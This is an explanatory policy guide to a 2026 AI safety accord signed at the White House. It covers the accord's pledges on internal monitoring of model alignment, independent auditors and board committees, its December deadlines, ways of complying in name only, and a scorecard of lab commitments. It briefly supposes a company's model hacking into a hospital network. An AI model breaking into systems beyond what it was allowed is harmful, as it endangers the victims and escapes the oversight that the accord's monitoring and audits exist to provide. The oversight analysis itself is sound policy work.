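Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A moral obligation gives nobody the right to sue, so a company that breaks the accord mostly risks embarrassment if it is caught. A company that falsely claimed to have complied would run a greater risk, because laws against misleading safety claims could apply.

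A checker should save the signed pages that Trump posted on his Truth Social account and work from those, because published quotations of the accord differ. Duball quotes it as requiring that models do not hack or access systems "in intended ways", while Mascellino has "unintended", which must be the meaning. The checker should also confirm which legal entity is committed, since Elon Musk signed for xAI but the White House's December list of companies has SpaceX.

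The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. A report by the news site Semafor, carried in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls them "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord". The dates in the table come from Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The last two columns are suggestions for what a checker might write down before each deadline.

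| Pledge in September | Deadline set in December | What would count as performance | How to comply in name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | A published standard that covers unreleased models, with a date for each control and figures on how much AI activity the company monitors | Put a new title on the existing safety policy, and date the difficult controls years ahead |
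| An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form a team by 31 December 2026 | A named head, full-time staff who didn't build the controls, and a direct line to the board | Rename an existing team, or appoint part-timers who report to the head of product |
| An independent auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | A named auditor, a published contract, and a date for the first public report | Sign a contract for a small review of one released model |
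| An independent board committee that oversees the teams and auditors and makes sure the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | A meeting at which directors without ties to management question the auditor alone, and a published list of what they decided | Hold a half-hour call, or record that the company aimed to hold one |

A checker who saved both texts will notice that the December duties are weaker. The September text provides for a team to check the controls, while the December version provides for a team "to monitor model safety", which could describe the people who run the controls. The board committee had a duty to oversee the company in September, but in December it only aims to meet. Meeting the December deadlines wouldn't fulfill the September pledges, so the checker should list and judge the two sets of duties separately.

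Hiring an auditor will be easy for some of the six companies. Anthropic already gives METR access inside the company and works with Accenture, so it may only have to decide which of them to name. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, so a checker should decide now whether "hire" requires payment. It shouldn't, because the September text accepts an "evaluator" and an unpaid one is more independent. The deadline could bring a real change at a company that doesn't already work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

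The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent problems. It recommends that evaluators cover, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. By that standard, if a company hired its auditor on 31 December, the first public report would be due by the end of March.

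The accord doesn't specify who counts as an auditor either. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commercial auditor asks for rules, arguing that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. The writer has a business interest in saying so, but the problem is real. A careful six-month audit and a superficial two-week one would both meet the deadline, and the superficial one would cost less.

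The internal standards have a similar gap. Each company decides what "minimum" means, and no agreed technical standard exists. In October, UK AISI was still inviting developers to help work out best practice that might later inform formal standards. A checker could compare the six companies' documents on 1 February and list every control that at least three of them have adopted. Any company missing one of those controls would then have to explain why.

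Some boards will find it hard to form an independent committee. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace directors who displease him. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, not the company's. A fair checker would accept that committee and note the difference, though a strict reader could say that the accord asks for a committee of the company's own directors.

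The accord is for companies that train and deploy frontier models, but Nvidia mainly sells chips. Wang and colleagues found the same mismatch in the 2023 commitments and recommend tailoring promises to each company's role. If Nvidia thinks none of its models qualify, it has promised almost nothing, so it should list which ones the accord covers.

The plainest duty in the accord, which applied as soon as companies signed, is that they should ensure their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. If a company's model breaks into a hospital's network, the company has failed at that duty, however good its roadmap is. This is the promise outsiders are most likely to catch a company breaking, because the victim can often report the break-in without the company's help. The task force may hear of it as well. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026)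 reports that the task force told AI companies in October to report incidents.

Suppose that on 30 December a company announces it has engaged "a leading independent firm" and gives no name. The checker's log might then look like this:

| Date | Duty | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Hire an external auditor (December) | Not enough evidence | The company won't name the firm, so nobody can confirm the contract or the firm's independence |
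| 1 January 2027 | Have an auditor assess the controls (September) | Not yet due | No date exists. The checker tells the company that it will review this duty on 30 June |

If the company names a suitable firm on 10 January and the contract is dated 29 December, the first verdict changes to "kept". If the contract is dated 8 January, the verdict changes to "broken", but the checker should note that the company was only eight days late. Setting a review date for the second duty matters more, because without one a company could keep preparing for an audit for years without ever being late.

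### A scorecard for the five tests

The scorecard applies the five tests to one commitment from each topic covered earlier, as worded in early December 2026. Under "costly to break", "yes" means someone outside the company can enforce the promise, "partly" means an outsider would probably expose a breach, and "no" means neither is likely. Some ratings are debatable. For example, OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival gets a "partly" under "hard to change alone" because California can insist that OpenAI keep publishing it, but a harsher judge might give it a "no".

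| Commitment | Specific | Observable by outsiders | Costly to break | Hard to change alone | Relevant to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will stop if it no longer believes it can build AI safely | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI will halt development at its "Critical" threshold for AI research until it has specified safeguards | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Developers in the voluntary US scheme give the government up to 30 days to test a model | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
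| Anthropic gives METR employee-like access | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI, and help it | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| OpenAI's directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
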